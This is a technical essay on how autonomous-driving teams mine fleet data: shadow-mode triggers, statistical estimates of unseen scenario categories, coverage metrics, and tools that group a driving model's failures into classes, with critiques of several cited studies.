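The comparison needs computing power on the vehicle. Su, writing for the Chinese trade site 42HOW, reported a few years ago that most Chinese production cars with driver assistance used a closed chip from Mobileye that did not let carmakers run their own software beside it. A second chip would have added cost to every car, so Su expected carmakers to run shadow mode on only a few vehicles.

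### Kinds of trigger

Shadow mode now covers much more than comparison with the driver. In 2021, Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, said at CVPR, a computer vision conference, that the company had developed 221 triggers. Su reports this secondhand and gives two examples, a mismatch between radar and camera and a detection box that shakes too much, but does not say how often either fired. The types of trigger below can run at the same time.

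| Trigger | It fires when | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with the driver | The planned path and the driven path differ too much | Braking for traffic lights on a lorry | Errors that driver and software share |
| Disagreement between sensors | The radar detects an object and the camera doesn't, or the reverse | A trailer that the camera overlooks | Objects that no sensor detects |
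| Unstable detections | The box around an object jumps or disappears between frames | Glare that hides a car for a moment | An object that is wrong in every frame |
| Hard braking | Deceleration stays above a limit for a set time | A late reaction to a queue | A near miss at constant speed |
| Learned classifier | A small model's score for a chosen situation is high enough | A school bus with its stop sign out | Situations without training examples |

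Triggers for unstable detections can catch detector errors that comparisons with the driver miss. If the detector loses a car for a few frames, tracking software usually bridges the gap, and the planned path doesn't change. Su notes that some companies therefore compare the raw detections with the smoothed track and upload the clip if they differ sharply. This reveals the weakness in the detector before it is large enough to affect the driving.

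Like a query, a classifier finds only situations that somebody has named, and it also needs enough examples for training. But an engineer who finds one lorry carrying traffic lights through a disagreement can train a classifier on that image and similar ones, then send the classifier to the fleet to collect more examples.

The hard-braking events that California has added to its reports show how thresholds determine which moments are captured. As the DMV described the rule in February 2026, an event counts if the vehicle brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, loses at least 3 m/s, and is on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. Braking at exactly 5 m/s² for half a second removes only 2.5 m/s, so the braking has to be a little longer or harder to count. A vehicle that brakes hard for a child on a 25 mph street produces no report, and a company that used the same rule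 for its own uploads would have no recording of the event either.

### A thousand false alarms for each useful clip

Suppose engineers want to record an event that occurs once per million kilometres. A trigger detects 95% of these events and raises one false alarm per 1,000 km. Over a million kilometres, the vehicle uploads on average 0.95 true events and 1,000 false ones, or about 1,050 false uploads for every true one.

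Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly help, because there would still be 1,000 false uploads for each true one. Cutting false alarms to one per 100,000 km instead would leave about 11 false uploads for each true one. For rare events, reducing false alarms helps far more than gaining the last few percentage points of detection.

A car that drives 12,000 km a year uploads about 12 false clips. At 30 seconds and 5 megabytes per second, each clip takes 150 megabytes, so the car uploads a manageable 1.8 gigabytes of false clips a year. But a million such cars would send engineers 12 million false clips and 11,400 true ones, which would take about 100,000 hours to watch. The fleet therefore needs a second filter on the company's servers, where larger models can run. If that filter kept 90% of the true clips and 1% of the false ones, about 130,000 clips would remain, of which roughly 10,000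 would be true.

If a filter on a server turns out to be bad, engineers can fix it and search the same clips again, but a car has already overwritten any data that didn't set off its trigger. Lowering the trigger's threshold therefore affects only future driving. The missing data also makes a trigger's detection rate hard to measure. The 95% in the example would have to come from staged events, or from test vehicles that keep everything.

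Even correct uploads give a distorted picture of traffic. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 cut-ins by low trailers, and drivers brake hard in 100 of them. If a trigger saves half of the cases with hard braking and 1% of the others, it produces 50 clips with hard braking and 9 without. Drivers then appear to brake hard in 85% of these cut-ins, when the true figure is 10%. Engineers who know both rates can correct for this by counting each clip with hard braking twice and each of the others 100 times, but no weighting can correct for a situation that the trigger never saves. One remedy is to save some moments at random. Random clips show how common ordinary situations are, but 10,000 clips of 30 seconds at 50 km/h cover only about 4,200 km, so they will almost certainly miss an event that happens once per million kilometres.

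### Where comparison breaks down

Comparing software with a driver treats the driver as the standard, but drivers make mistakes and differ from each other. Su quotes an engineer's example in which the trigger fires because a driver coasts to save fuel and the software doesn't, though neither is wrong. Another engineer, Wang Haowei, suggested that a large difference probably means the driver made a mistake, such as pressing the wrong pedal, while a small one means the software could be improved. This rule works for pedal mistakes, but it would misclassify the software's worst errors as the driver's. If the software fails to detect a pedestrian and the driver brakes hard, the difference is large and the driver is right.

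The consequences of a path that the software planned but never drove are also unknown. If the software plans to merge into a gap and the driver waits, nobody can observe whether the car behind would have made room. Waymo makes the same point about replayed recordings, in which the surrounding traffic moves but does not respond to the vehicle. Waymo addresses this with closed-loop simulation, in which other vehicles react, but the results then depend on how well the simulated drivers resemble real ones.

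Small errors also go undetected in shadow mode, because the software starts each new plan from wherever the human has put the car, so the errors don't build up. If the software tends to drift 10 cm to the left per second, the difference over a two-second comparison is 20 cm, well below any sensible limit. If it were driving and didn't correct itself, the car would be a metre off its line after ten seconds.

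Signals that share an error do not disagree. Suppose a camera misses 200 of 10,000 low trailers and the radar misses 500, including 100 that both miss because a low, empty trailer is hard for either to detect. The trigger for disagreement between sensors uploads 500 clips, of which 100 show the camera's misses. The 100 cases in which neither sensor detected the trailer are not recorded unless another trigger fires. An engineer who relied on the uploads would put the camera's error rate at half its true value and would miss the cases in which the car was in most danger.

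Software trained on human driving is more likely to make the same errors as the driver. If most drivers roll through a certain stop sign, the software will plan to do the same, and the comparison will show no difference. The paths also match when a driver passes close to a cyclist without noticing and the software fails to detect the cyclist too. With no braking and no difference between the paths, the computer overwrites the recording.

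## How many scenario types has the fleet not yet seen?

Engineers who search fleet logs need a way to judge how many scenario types the logs do not yet contain. Statisticians can estimate something about these missing types from how often each known type occurs and how often new ones still turn up.

### The coupon collector's problem

Suppose a collector buys sealed packets, each containing one random picture of a football player, and wants to know how many packets it will take to get every player. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat each recorded scenario as a packet and its category as the player inside. The collector knows how many players there are, whereas engineers don't know how many categories exist. Hauer and colleagues therefore add an imaginary one:

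1. Engineers sort the recorded scenarios into the known categories and work out what share each one has.
2. They add one imaginary category with a probability p of their choosing, and scale down the other shares so that the total is still 1.
3. A program draws scenarios at random until every category, including the imaginary one, has come up at least once. It repeats this many times.
4. The program reports the number of draws that was enough in 95% of the runs.

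If the log contains more scenarios than this and no new category has appeared, Hauer and colleagues consider the list complete for categories with a probability of at least p.

A short formula gives nearly the same answer without a simulation. The probability that a random scenario does not belong to the imaginary category is 1 − p, so the probability that n independent scenarios all miss it is (1 − p)^n. For this to be at most 5%,

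n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.0001, this gives 29,956 scenarios. For small p the result is close to 3/p, the same rule that requires 300 million miles to show a rate below one death per 100 million miles.

Hauer and colleagues tried the method on four lists of categories. Three are fictional, and the six-category list comes from US driving data.

| Known categories | Probability of the rarest | Needed at p = 0.001 | At p = 0.0001 | At p = 0.00001 |
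|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| 15, motorway | 0.025 | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| 45, motorway | 0.003 | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| 6, city | 0.0019 | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
| 30, city | 0.0001 | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |

Most of the figures agree with the formula to within about 2%. In the last column, the figures for the two motorway lists are 11% too high. This fits a probability of 0.000009 instead of 0.00001, so the simulation may have contained a rounding error.

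The 30-category list needs far more scenarios because 15 of its known categories are very rare, and the program must draw each of them again. But engineers already have these categories in their catalogue and don't need to see them again. The formula is a better way to determine whether an unseen category exists, and its result depends only on p.

The 95% is also easy to misread. Hauer and colleagues calculate a 99% probability that a log of 50,000 scenarios would include a further category with p of 0.0001 or more if one existed, but they describe this as the probability that no such category exists. The probability that one exists also depends on what engineers expected beforehand, and they should expect more surprises in a city the fleet has just entered than on a motorway it has driven for years.

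### One motorway dataset with 64, 128 or 253 categories

*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to categories that a neural network formed from the highD motorway recordings. As in the team's later study of behaviour changes, the network compresses each scenario and assigns it to the nearest entry in its codebook, a table of learned reference lists in which each entry is a category. Each scenario lasts three seconds and contains the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles.

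The team chooses the size of the codebook before training, but such networks often leave part of it unused. An earlier network filled only 49 of 60 entries. Roßberg and colleagues therefore used a variant that also moves each entry z towards a, the nearest compressed scenario in the current batch of training data:

new z = (1 − α) z + α a

The value of α depends on how many scenarios have recently used the entry. It is below 0.00005 for an entry with an average share of the scenarios, which hardly moves, and close to 1 for an entry that no scenario uses, which jumps to the nearest scenario. With this rule, the network filled all 64 entries of the smallest codebook, all 128 of the next and 253 of 256 in the largest.

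The team then calculated how many scenarios a dataset would need for 95% confidence:

| Categories | Needed at p = 0.001 | At p = 0.0001 | At p = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

The training data contained 9,841 scenarios. At p = 0.001, this is more than enough if the recordings are divided into 64 categories, but only about a third of what is needed if the same recordings are divided into 128.

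The jump probably comes from categories with a single example. If a category holds one of 9,841 scenarios, its estimated probability is 1/9,841, and by the formula, it would take about 29,500 scenarios to be 95% sure of drawing it again. With two such categories, it would take about 36,200 to be 95% sure of drawing both. These numbers are close to the team's results for 128 and 253 categories. As in the 30-category city list, the extra data would only turn up known categories again. The chance that 9,841 random scenarios would miss an unseen category with p = 0.001 is about 1 in 19,000, however many categories the codebook has.

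Roßberg and colleagues describe their figures as approximate because they stopped at 100,000 simulated runs, and a precise calculation would have needed up to trillions. Three figures in the table are slightly below the formula's minimum, which would be impossible with an exact calculation.

A larger problem is that the team balanced the data by manoeuvre, so vehicles about to keep their lane, change left and change right each make up about a third. On a real motorway, most three-second windows contain no lane change. Suppose lane changes follow 3% of ordinary windows instead of two thirds. A lane-change category with 0.1% of the balanced data would then make up only 0.0045% of scenarios on the road, and the fleet would need about 67,000 scenarios, instead of 3,000, to be 95% sure of recording it at least once. The category shares in this study are therefore not a sound basis for deciding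 how much driving is enough.

### What 30,000 scenarios leave out

Thirty thousand scenarios, each a three-second window, add up to only 25 hours of driving. A category with p = 0.0001 appears on average once in 8.3 hours, but rarer events matter far more for safety. At 100 km/h, a car covers 83 m in three seconds, so an event that happens once per million kilometres has a probability of about 1 in 12 million per window. The formula then requires 36 million windows, or three million kilometres.

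The calculation also assumes that only one category is missing. If 100 are missing, each with p = 0.0001, the chance of seeing all of them in n scenarios is about (1 − e^(−np))^100, which reaches 95% only at about 76,000 scenarios. After 30,000, the fleet would on average have found 95 and still lack five. About nine of the 95 would have first appeared within the last 10,000 scenarios, which would give engineers some warning that others might remain.

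Many categories could also have probabilities below the chosen p. If 10,000 categories each have a probability of one in a million, together they make up 1% of driving. After 30,000 scenarios, the fleet would have encountered about 300 of them. The list could be complete for every category with p of at least 0.0001, yet almost one scenario in a hundred would still belong to a category that nobody has recorded.

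The formula also assumes that scenarios are independent, but in recorded driving they rarely are. Suppose a category occurs only in snow, it snows on one day in a hundred, and one scenario in a hundred on those days belongs to the category, so its overall probability is 0.0001. A team that records 1,000 scenarios a day for 30 days collects the required 30,000, but has a 74% chance (0.99^30) of recording no snowy days. It would need about 300 days for 95% confidence, and more if snowy days cluster. Hauer and colleagues similarly warn that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal mountain scenarios.

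The formula also gives a meaningless answer for clips selected by triggers on customers' cars, because these clips are not a random sample of traffic. Engineers could apply it to clips that the cars save at random.

Traffic also changes. A log recorded before shared electric scooters arrived in a city contains no examples of how their riders behave at junctions, however complete it was at the time.

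### Categories seen only once

With Good–Turing estimation, engineers can approximate the probability that the next item belongs to a category not yet seen, without guessing how many rare categories exist or how rare they are. *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) gives this probability as roughly the number of categories seen exactly once, divided by the sample size. According to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), the method originated in the attempt to break the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War.

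If category i has probability pᵢ, the chance that n scenarios all miss it is (1 − pᵢ)^n, so the expected total probability of the unseen categories is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n. The chance that category i appears exactly once is n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Summing this over all categories and dividing by n gives the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1), which is almost identical. The number of categories seen exactly once, divided by n, therefore estimates the unseen probability. This doesn't require knowing how many categories exist or how probable each one is.

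Suppose a team sorts 20,000 random scenarios into categories and finds 12 categories with one example each. The estimated chance that a new scenario belongs to a category not yet on the list is 12/20,000, or 0.06%, which is about one in 1,700. If each scenario lasts three seconds, the fleet would meet one from an unlisted category roughly every 83 minutes of driving.

The two cases of many missing categories show how well the rule works on average after 30,000 scenarios:

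| | 100 categories with p = 0.0001 | 10,000 categories with p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Found so far | 95 | 296 |
| Still missing | 5 | 9,704 |
| Seen exactly once | 15 | 291 |
| True share of driving in missing categories | 0.05% | 0.97% |
| Good–Turing estimate | 0.05% | 0.97% |

Any single estimate varies by chance. In the case with 100 categories, the number seen once would typically lie between 11 and 19, which gives estimates from 0.04% to 0.06%. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case expected squared error is about 0.61/n, which for 30,000 scenarios means a typical error of 0.45 percentage points. That is nine times the true share in the 100-category example.

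The estimate gives only the combined probability of the unseen categories, so the 0.06% in the team's log could be one category or 600 categories with a probability of one in a million each. Ecologists face the same question when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. A common lower bound on that number, due to the statistician Anne Chao, is f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of species seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. In the case with 10,000 categories, about 291 would turn up once and four or five twice, which gives roughly 9,700, the right answer. But if only two categories happened to turn up twice, the formula would give about 21,000, and if eight did, it would give about 5,300.

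The estimate works only if the sorting allows new categories. If annotators put everything odd under "other", no oddity counts as a category seen once, and the estimate falls towards zero. The codebooks in Roßberg's study have a similar flaw, because the software must assign every scenario to an existing entry and the training rule moves idle entries until they are in use. Labelling errors inflate the estimate. If sensor faults create 30 false categories with one example each in a log of 30,000 scenarios, they add 0.1 percentage points.

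Dependence between scenarios can also hide a rare category. If the fleet meets a snow scenario ten times in one storm, the category no longer counts as seen once, even though it appeared on only one day. Engineers can avoid this by counting the days on which each category appears. If six categories have each appeared on exactly one of 60 recording days, the fleet should meet about 6/60, or 0.1, new categories on the next day.

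The closest application to driving is Celin's master's thesis, *Data completeness assessment for real-world traffic scenarios* (2019), written with the Dutch research organisation TNO. Celin objected that Hauer's method needs prior knowledge of how likely a new scenario is, and instead used estimators that biologists use to count animal species. Celin tested them on part of a real-traffic database where the true number of classes was known, then on the whole database, and compared the result with a method in which experts define the possible classes. Ries's thesis on clustering also estimates how many scenarios remain unknown.

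*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea to categories with too few examples, since one example may put a category on a list but is rarely enough to train a system on. It measures the total probability of all states with fewer than a chosen number of examples. The paper tests this measure on data from wearable sensors and hospital admissions, not on driving. In one set of 1,533 sensor recordings, describing each by activity alone gave 14 states. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78, and the share held by states with too few examples rose. Under a still finer description, states with fewer than five examples held about 95% of the total. These shares come from observed frequencies, which assign zero probability to anything not yet recorded, so they exclude the unseen part that Good–Turing estimation was designed to measure.

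Splitting a fleet's cut-ins by vehicle, weather and road would likewise increase its estimated unseen share. It makes sense to state a completeness figure only with the rules used to sort the scenarios.

### Coverage and completeness

The estimates so far concern things that nobody has listed. Coverage metrics start from a list and measure how much of it the collected scenarios account for. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, define four of them. The tag-based metric uses a set of tags L, such as "truck" or "rain", and a set of scenario categories C:

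coverage(n) = [sum over all tags and categories of min(n, N)] / (n × |L| × |C|)

Here N is the number of scenarios in a category that carry a tag, and n is the number the engineers want. Suppose they want 10 examples of each combination and have 40 cut-ins by day, 4 in rain, 200 braking lead vehicles by day and none in rain. The coverage is (10 + 4 + 10 + 0)/40, or 60%. Each count is capped at 10, so extra daytime scenarios cannot make up for the missing rain scenarios.

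The other three metrics measure how much of the recorded data the scenarios account for:

| Metric | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Time-based | Moments that fall within at least one scenario |
| Actor-based | Relevant vehicles that take part in at least one scenario |
| Actor-over-time-based | How much of the time each relevant vehicle takes part in one while it is nearby |

De Gelder and colleagues applied the metrics to highD, with ten categories and 18 tags for vehicle types, positions and movements. The rarest of the 180 combinations of category and tag had 12 examples, so tag-based coverage was 100% for n = 10. None of the tags described the weather or the road, so the result doesn't apply to driving in rain or on city streets.

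Time-based coverage was about 75%. The other quarter of the moments matched none of the ten categories, usually because there was no vehicle ahead. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise coverage to 100%. De Gelder and colleagues note that a list with two entries, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would also reach 100% and still miss important information. Falsely detected scenarios also raise coverage.

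The actor-based metric may be more useful for mining because it identifies vehicles that no category describes. In highD, every vehicle within 10 m ahead in the same lane took part in a scenario, but no category gave a role to a vehicle two lanes away. If such a vehicle stopped suddenly, an engineer reviewing the uncovered vehicles might find it, but would also have to look through thousands of cars that were driving normally.

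De Gelder and colleagues distinguish coverage from completeness, which requires that the driving data contain all relevant details of the ODD and that the scenarios describe all relevant details in the data. If the sensors failed to record a cyclist's path, the data would be incomplete, but coverage would still be perfect if every recorded vehicle belonged to a scenario. De Gelder and colleagues leave measuring completeness to future work. The coupon-collector calculation and Good–Turing estimation address part of the problem because they concern categories absent from the list, but neither can detect a cyclist whom the sensors never record.

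Glasmacher, Schuldes and colleagues (2023), in *Acquire Driving Scenarios Efficiently*, estimate the gap within a category by extrapolation. They describe each scenario by two numbers, the speeds at which a road user enters and leaves the scene, and draw a small ellipse around each point. As they add scenarios, the total area V of the ellipses grows ever more slowly, and they fit a curve to it:

V(x) = a (1 − e^(−b x^c))

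Here x is the number of scenarios, a is the area the curve approaches, and b and c set its shape. For 13,599 scenarios from inD, a set of drone recordings of German junctions, the area had reached 81.52% of a. With a larger internal dataset of about 1.6 million paths, the curve did not settle, because rare recording errors kept adding new areas. As with categories seen once, the method cannot distinguish these errors from rare events.

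They also assume, based on expert judgement, that labelling a ten-second scenario costs €90 for drone recordings, €240 for roadside sensors and €740 for a car's own sensors. At these prices, 30,000 labelled scenarios would cost €2.7 million from drones and €22.2 million from cars.

### Coverage of a tree of features

The number of possible categories in a tree-based catalogue is known in advance. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) arranges features such as "junction", "oncoming traffic" and "pedestrian crossed" in a tree. A feature counts as present if a logical formula holds for the recording. For example, "in a junction" requires the vehicle to be on a junction for at least 80% of the recorded moments. Each combination of features that the tree allows is a scenario class. The tree excludes some combinations that make no sense, such as a lane change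 on a road with one lane. Three independent yes-or-no features give 2³, or 8, classes, so a log that contains only one class covers 12.5% of them.

The team simulated 100 drives of five minutes with up to 200 vehicles each and treated every vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle. This gave 113,767 segments and 1,104 hours of driving. Coverage depended heavily on which part of the tree they used:

| Features in the tree | Classes covered |
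|---|---|
| Roads, signs and the ego vehicle's manoeuvres | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
| Other road users | 72% |
| Roads and other road users together | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

The simulated vehicles had covered every road class after 12,233 segments, but about 5,000 classes make up the full tree, and 3,702 of them were still unseen at the end. Some are missing only because of the maps. For example, a yield sign and dense traffic never occurred together because the only junction with a yield sign was on a small side road. The tree-based figure therefore counts imaginable combinations that the log lacks, whether or not they ever happen.

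Even if a low percentage means that most classes are missing, those classes could make up only a tiny share of the simulated driving. For roads and other road users together, 15 of the 175 observed classes held 75% of the segments. A Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share requires the number of classes that occurred exactly once, which Schallau and colleagues do not report.

Testing all the combinations is also hard. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* (2019) estimated that matching the distance required for a mileage-based proof would take about ten times as many scenarios as its authors thought feasible to simulate.

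Adding a feature to the tree changes the figures even if the data stay the same. Adding "low trailer" as a yes-or-no feature applicable to every class would bring the full tree to about 10,000 classes. If no simulated vehicle was a low trailer, coverage would fall from 26% to 13%. That drop would be useful information if a driving system fails to detect such trailers, and a distraction if it detects them as well as any other vehicle. Neither the tree nor the log of segments shows which is true.

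## Can a system's own failures be sorted into a catalogue?

Whether a scenario tree should include "low trailer" depends on whether the system under test fails on low trailers, so engineers can start from the failures. They run the system on recorded data, collect the cases it gets wrong and look for what those cases have in common. Repeated failures that appear to have the same cause form a failure class, and a list of such classes is a catalogue for that one system.

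A single failure is weak evidence of a recurring problem. A detector might miss a pedestrian because of a one-off reflection, or appear to miss one because somebody labelled a statue as a person. Most of the work is therefore checking whether similar cases also fail.

### From one missed pedestrian to a failure class

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance chips and software to carmakers, described an automated version of this work in May 2026. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) explains how the tool, Meteor, works. Its central part is an agent, a language model that can also interpret images and run searches. The agent looks for groups of recordings on which the driving model has a high loss, meaning that its output is far from the labelled answer.

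1. A vision-language model indexes millions of hours of driving. For each clip, it writes a description of about 120 words, scores the scene for visibility, rarity and complexity, and notes the time of day, weather and type of road. The index also holds embeddings of whole clips, single frames and single objects.
2. The agent examines each case that the driving model gets wrong in its training data and proposes a cause.
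3. It writes search queries that should return other cases with the same cause.
4. Software runs the queries and ranks the results again, and the agent picks the most informative ones.
5. The driving model runs on these cases. If its loss is significantly worse than its average loss, Meteor accepts the proposed cause as a failure class.
6. Samples from the class go into the model's training.

In Mobileye's main example, the agent proposed that the detector relies on seeing a head, a torso and legs together, so it ranks a person too low if a car's bonnet, bulky clothing or the edge of the image hides one of them. The queries included "torso visible, no legs", "feet hidden by car hood" and "draped clothing person". A man behind a bonnet and a woman in a long cloak belong in the same category only because this detector depends on seeing legs. They have little in common as traffic situations,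 and neither is unusual enough for a novelty detector to flag.

In a second example, from Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), the detector ranks small, low-lying obstacles too low when they blend into the road or are far away. If the recordings contain too few examples of a class, a companion tool, Genario, generates synthetic video of it in different light, weather and road layouts.

Mobileye's posts report no measured gain and do not give the number of classes found, the share of proposed causes that passed the test, or the failure rate before and after training. They also do not define "informative" in step 4, which affects the test in step 5. Suppose the queries return 500 clips and the model fails on 25 of them, or 5%, which is also its average failure rate. If the agent keeps the 50 clips with the highest loss, and these include all 25 failures, the failure rate in the group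 is 50%, and an ordinary group looks like a failure class. Testing on a random sample of the matching clips would avoid this.

### Looking for the worst group

Ordinary training lowers the average loss over all examples, so it gives little weight to a rare failure even if the model fails every time. The figures in this example are invented:

| Images in the training set | Number | Average loss | Share of total loss |
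|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 999,799 | 0.01 | 96.1% |
| Pedestrians with hidden legs | 200 | 2 | 3.8% |
| An empty road labelled as containing a person | 1 | 9 | 0.1% |

A 5% improvement on the ordinary images would lower the total loss more than fixing every error on the hidden pedestrians. The opposite approach is to train only on the worst example, but here that example is the mislabelled road, so the model would learn to detect people who aren't there. Boosting, an older technique that gives more weight to the examples a model gets wrong, has the same weakness.

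Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose to look for the worst group instead, which they call scenario boosting. The objective is

min over θ, max over s: average loss of model θ on examples from G(s)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and s for a scenario category described in words, such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic". G(s) is a source of recorded or generated variations of that category. Meteor searches for the category with the highest average loss, training lowers the loss on it, and the two steps repeat. Other pictures of empty roads have correct labels, so the average loss over them is about 0.01. The average over hidden pedestrians remains 2, so the search selects hidden pedestrians.

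The result depends on how broadly the agent words the category. If the training set has 20,000 pedestrians, including the 200 with hidden legs, the average loss for "pedestrian" is about 0.03. That is only three times the overall average, although the model fails badly on the 200. A very narrow description may match only a handful of images, and their average loss can be high by chance.

### Why rare cases are learned slowly

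A team could also collect more driving data and wait for the model to learn the rare cases by itself. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) use a simplified model in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* to argue that this takes far too long.

In the model, nine out of ten training examples are of one common kind with two equally good answers, much as a driver can pass an obstacle on the left or the right. Each of these examples shows one of the two answers, picked at random. The other tenth consists of many rare cases, each with one right answer. The network adjusts its parameters a little after every example.

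Consider a rare case with probability p. After T examples it has appeared about pT times, and each time it pushed the parameters in the right direction. The common examples push the same parameters at random. Most of these pushes cancel out, but a remainder of about √(T/d) is left, where d is the number of input dimensions. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td)

The network learns the case reliably once this ratio reaches about 1, which takes about 1/(dp²) examples. A case that is ten times rarer must therefore appear ten times as often in the training data before the network learns it. If d is 1,000 and the case has a probability of one in a million, the network needs a billion examples, of which 1,000 show the case. At a probability of one in ten million, it needs 100 billion, of which 10,000 show the case.

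Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua then assume that the rare cases follow a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common case has a probability proportional to i^(−β). If the network has learned every case up to rank i, the cases beyond it have a combined probability ε of roughly i^(1−β), and this is the remaining error. The case at rank i itself has a probability of roughly ε^(β/(β−1)). Putting this into 1/(dp²) shows that the error falls as

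ε ≈ T^−(β−1)/(2β)

up to a constant. For β = 1.25, the exponent is 0.25/2.5, so the error falls as T^−0.1. Halving it then takes 2^10, or about 1,000, times as much data, and lowering it from one in 100 to one in 10,000 takes 10^20 times as much. This is the case for mining. Since the number of examples needed depends on p², raising a case's share of the training data tenfold makes it a hundred times quicker to learn.

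The derivation is for a network with one hidden layer, and the claim that deep networks would do even worse is a conjecture. The β of 1.25 reproduces the slow improvement that researchers have measured in large language models and doesn't come from driving data. A β of 2 would give T^−0.25, which is much faster. The toy network also can't transfer what it learns from one rare case to another, because the right answers to the rare cases can be arbitrary. A real detector that has learned to recognise a person behind a bonnet probably does somewhat better on a person behind a bin. I think the argument is good evidence that rare cases are learned more slowly than their frequency alone would suggest, but the exact rate shouldn't be used in planning.

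The same assumption also limits what repair by class can achieve. In earlier slides for investors, Mobileye contrasted an optimistic long tail, where a few rare events make up much of the total probability, with a pessimistic one, where removing any single event hardly changes it. With β = 1.25 and an endless list of cases, the 100 most common cases make up about 72% of the tail, the top 10,000 make up 91%, and the top million make up 97%. If a system failed at the same rate in every case, fixing the 100 most common would prevent more failures than fixing the next 9,900.

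### Three causes from 27 collisions

*CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also starts from failures, but human experts supply the first explanations. The researchers, most of them from Westlake University and the carmaker Li Auto, worked with end-to-end planners on nuScenes, a public dataset of 20-second driving scenes. They counted a failure whenever the planned path came too close to the recorded position of a vehicle, pedestrian or barrier.

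The team had experts write ten explanations for each of 27 failures, then kept the three that won an anonymous vote. GPT-4o extracted keywords from these explanations. The team merged the keywords into 32 and clustered them into three groups, which GPT-4o labelled "Foreground", "Background" and "Weather". For each new failure, a vision-language model chooses among the three labels, describes the cause in more detail and turns the description into a data request, such as "dimly lit scenarios with blurry or unclear road markings". Software finds training scenes that fit the request and uses their layouts to generate new videos for training the planner.

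With only three labels, a test engineer can't tell from "weather" whether to look for fog, low sun or wet roads. The useful information is in the detailed descriptions, and these can be wrong. In a published rainy example, the expert's text and both machine-written explanations attribute the collision to a slippery road. But the test only compares a planned path with recorded positions, so tyres can't slip in it and lost grip can't have caused the failure. The grip explanation is what a person would expect to read in an accident report. Rain may have made the scene harder to see, which two of the three texts also mention.

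Ma and colleagues report that CorrectAD corrected 62.5% of failures on nuScenes. Their own case study supports a smaller figure. It follows the failures of a planner called UniAD on validation scenes through three rounds of training:

| Round | Still failing from the round before | New failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 22 |
| 1 | 18 | 1 | 19 |
| 2 | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 14 |

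The total fell by 36%. Of the 16 failures left after round 2, exactly 62.5% (10) remained after round 3, so the headline may give the share that was not fixed. The average collision rate did fall by 39%, from 0.31% to 0.19%, but for a second planner, VAD, it fell only from 0.22% to 0.20%. The abstract claims a 27% lower collision rate on Li Auto's data, but the results contain no collision rates for that data. The average distance between the planned and driven paths fell by 27%, from 0.85 m to 0.62 m.

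These percentages start from only 22 failures, so a few scenes either way would change them a lot. The method may well work, but the evidence for it is thin. Ma and colleagues also note that they count only collisions, so leaving the lane or running a red light without hitting anything does not count as a failure.

### Whether the groups are real

In machine learning, an error slice is a group of similar cases on which a model does badly. Early slice discovery algorithms clustered images using their embeddings and information about whether the model had got them wrong. A person then described what the images in each cluster had in common.

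In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could correctly describe where a model fails. They showed 15 computer science students sets of photographs in which a detector had often missed an object, such as a train or a giraffe. Some sets came from the algorithms Domino and PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of missed objects. The students wrote 180 descriptions of where the detector did badly. The team could find at least 15 matching images for 136 of these descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object.

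| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random missed objects | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino was significantly better than the random samples. When a student's description matched at least 15 of the 20 images in a set, it was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for the two algorithms overall, so a clear pattern was not a sign that a description was right. Three students saw each set, and all three described the same group in only a quarter of cases.

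Algorithms that look for errors can produce misleading sets of them. Suppose a detector finds 90% of stop signs in snow and 90% of all others. It misses 100 of every 1,000 snowy stop signs, and an algorithm can easily fill a set with 20 of those misses. The detector does no worse in snow, but people who see only that set would probably conclude that it fails there. A company that acted on this conclusion might needlessly send cars to record in snowy regions. Johnson and colleagues recommend testing each description of a failure on newly collected images that match it, and showing people images that contradict it.

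Later methods build in such a check. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Apple, 2025) has a language model list candidate reasons why a task might be hard and derive more from image captions. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits a candidate, and software tests whether errors rise with the score. If a detector misses 20% of bicycles that barely fit "partially occluded by a person" and 50% of those that fit it fully, the candidate passes. "Very distant cars" failed because the errors showed no consistent trend, and there were too few examples of cars hidden by trees to tell.

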